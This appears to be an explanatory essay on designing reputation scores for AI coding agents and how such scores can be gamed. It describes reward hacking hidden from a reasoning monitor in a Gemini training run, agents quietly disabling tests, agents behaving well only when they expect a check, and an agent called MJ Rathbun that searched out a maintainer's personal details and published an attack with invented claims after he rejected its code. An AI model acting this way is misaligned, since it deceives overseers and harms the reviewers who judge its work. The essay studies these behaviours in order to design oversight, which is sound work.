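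The member who chooses the easy questions hasn't broken any rule, but others have gone further. In a 2021 study of reputation gaming on Stack Overflow, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues describe voting rings whose members repeatedly upvote one another's posts. The members can be real people with one account each, so checks for sock puppets won't necessarily catch the ring.

An agent working in the company's code base could raise its survival score by choosing files that people rarely change. It could also add a small exception around a badly designed function instead of rewriting it, because a thorough rewrite gives colleagues more to object to. Each choice might be defensible on its own, but a team of agents working this way would earn excellent scores while the product slowly became harder to maintain.

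The company could detect this by tracking some measures that don't count toward the score. Suppose that after it introduces the score, the share of code that survives 30 days rises from 70% to 85%, while customers report as many faults as before and difficult tasks wait twice as long. The agents have probably changed which work they do more than how well they do it. Once the company adds faults and waiting times to the score, it will need other measures to check those.

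### Moving bad conduct out of sight

Penalties can also teach an agent to hide what the judge dislikes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accidental example from Google. In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, so the model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one.

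Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the intended task) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

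To see what these figures could mean together, suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and the 26% rise applies directly to the number of hacks:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A supervisor who counted hacking terms would think that hacking had fallen by more than half, although there were more hacks than before and four times as many silent ones. On these assumptions, the number of openly mentioned hacks fell only slightly, so much of the drop in hacking terms would have come from the model discussing its hacks less or in different words.

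This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, such terms stayed roughly as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Training favoured reasoning that avoided the penalty, and one way to avoid it was to leave out any mention of the hack, so the model didn't need to intend any deception. Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

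Reviewers could create the same pressure in a code base. Suppose an agent disables a failing test and says so in its change note. A reviewer reads the note and reverts the change, which lowers the agent's score. If another agent disables a test without a note and nobody notices, its score doesn't suffer. Over time, the company would get fewer notes about disabled tests, even if agents disabled just as many.

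A smaller penalty for faults that agents report themselves would encourage them to report. If reviewers find 30% of unreported faults and deduct 100 points for each one they find, an agent loses 30 points on average for each fault it hides. The penalty for a reported fault has to be less than 30 points, or the agent does better by hiding it. It shouldn't be zero, because an agent could then disable as many tests as it liked without losing points, as long as it reported each one.

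### Putting pressure on the judge

An agent that can't get its work past a reviewer can try to change the reviewer's mind by other means. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. The project had received a surge of poor AI-generated contributions, so it required a human who could show that they understood any new code. MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request under this policy.

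The agent then looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. It published a post accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy and claiming he felt threatened by AI. The post included some invented details. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including that a contributor's history can serve as evidence of hypocrisy and that one should "fight back".

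Open records make reputation scores possible because anyone can inspect a contributor's work. In this case, the agent could also use those records against whoever judged its work.

A later post on The Shamblog reconstructs the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This suggests software was doing the work, but doesn't show whose idea the attack was. The agent kept submitting code to other projects, and at first nobody came forward as its operator.

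The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to The Shamblog, the agent ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything it did. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent to be more professional. They left it running for six more days.

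The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The file didn't mention maintainers or include any instruction to attack anyone.

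Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are informed guesses, since the operator's version of events can't be verified and Shambaugh was the target. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

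The MJ Rathbun case shows that an agent, or someone using one, can put pressure on a reviewer with very little effort. It doesn't show that scores cause attacks, because as far as anyone knows, MJ Rathbun wasn't trying to raise a reputation score. But a score that depends on reviewers' verdicts would add a motive.

Weighting judges by their own scores makes the most respected reviewers the most attractive targets. In Chatterjee and colleagues' formula, the verdict of an editor with a reputation of 1,000 counts about 70 times as much as a newcomer's, so an agent that frightens this editor into leaving its work alone gains as much as it would from winning over about 70 newcomers. If the editor avoids the agent's changes because he expects a fight, the agent is rid of its most effective critic, even if he never approves bad work.

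Reputation can restrain such behaviour when there is someone to hold responsible. A senior reporter at Ars Technica, a technology news site, used AI and published invented quotes about this case. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the site and the reporter had reputations to protect, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator had put no reputation at risk.

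The company has an easier task than matplotlib because it knows who runs its agents. It can require agents to dispute verdicts only through an appeal that a second engineer reads, and it can count it against the supplier's record if an agent tries to reach the first reviewer elsewhere. It should still allow appeals, because reviewers make mistakes and a polite explanation of why a change is correct is useful, unlike a search through the reviewer's past.

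### Hiding the score

WikiTrust hid its users' scores, and a company could do the same. An agent that can't see its score has more trouble finding out which tricks work or how far it is from a threshold. But secrecy also makes it harder for the agent to learn to protect its score, and it prevents the agent's supplier from pointing out mistakes in it.

The company can show the scores only to its engineers without hiding who did what, because every commit can stay under its author's name. In McKee and colleagues' study, anonymous players cleaned less because the other players couldn't tell who had done the work.

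The score may be hard to hide, even from an agent that doesn't know the formula. If the agent's changes are suddenly accepted without review, it can guess that its score has passed some threshold.

Secrecy may also encourage an agent to work out when someone is checking. OpenAI has published excerpts in which its models reason about possible hidden tests and whether anyone would notice that they had broken an instruction. An agent that behaves well only when it expects a check could earn an excellent hidden score if it guesses well. The company would do better to announce that it audits changes at random and keep secret only which ones it will pick.

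Hiding the reviewer's name protects more directly against pressure. MJ Rathbun could attack Shambaugh because his name was on the decision. If the company's agents see only that "a reviewer" rejected a change, they have nobody in particular to pursue. But anonymity also makes a careless or biased reviewer harder to challenge, so at least one engineer should be able to see who made each decision.

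### Access and training

A score can determine what an agent may do, such as whether its changes are accepted without review. It can also be used in training, which is riskier because it changes how the agent behaves on every later task.

Suppose an agent adds pointless comments in 2% of its changes, and these changes score slightly higher than the rest. If the company uses the score only to decide access, the figure will probably stay near 2%, unless the agent knows about the score and decides to add more. Now suppose the company trains the agent on the score, and each round of training raises the odds of a pointless comment by 20%. After 30 rounds, 83% of the agent's changes will contain one. Hiding the score from the agent gives little protection in this case, because training reinforces whatever scored well, whether or not the agent knows the score exists.

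If reviewers sometimes give in when an agent complains, a company that trains the agent on their final verdicts is training it to complain. Similarly, the AI writer on Community Notes that learned from past ratings may have learned to please its raters instead of informing readers.

| | Score decides access | Score feeds into training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the score | Good conduct up to a threshold and less care after it; pressure on reviewers who stand in the way | Whatever the score counts becomes a habit, as does any pressure that has worked |
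| Score is hidden | Guesses about when someone is checking; mistakes that suppliers can't contest | The same habits, including concealment, without the agent ever knowing about the score |

If a company uses a score only to decide access, the threshold is still a target. If an agent's changes skip review once its score reaches 500, its supplier has a strong reason to be careful until then and much less reason afterwards. The company can reduce the temptation by cutting reviews gradually as the score rises. An agent with a score of 100 might have 80% of its changes reviewed, one with 500 might have 30%, and even the best might have 5%. An agent that becomes careless at a high score would then lose points in some of those reviews, and the company would review more of its work.
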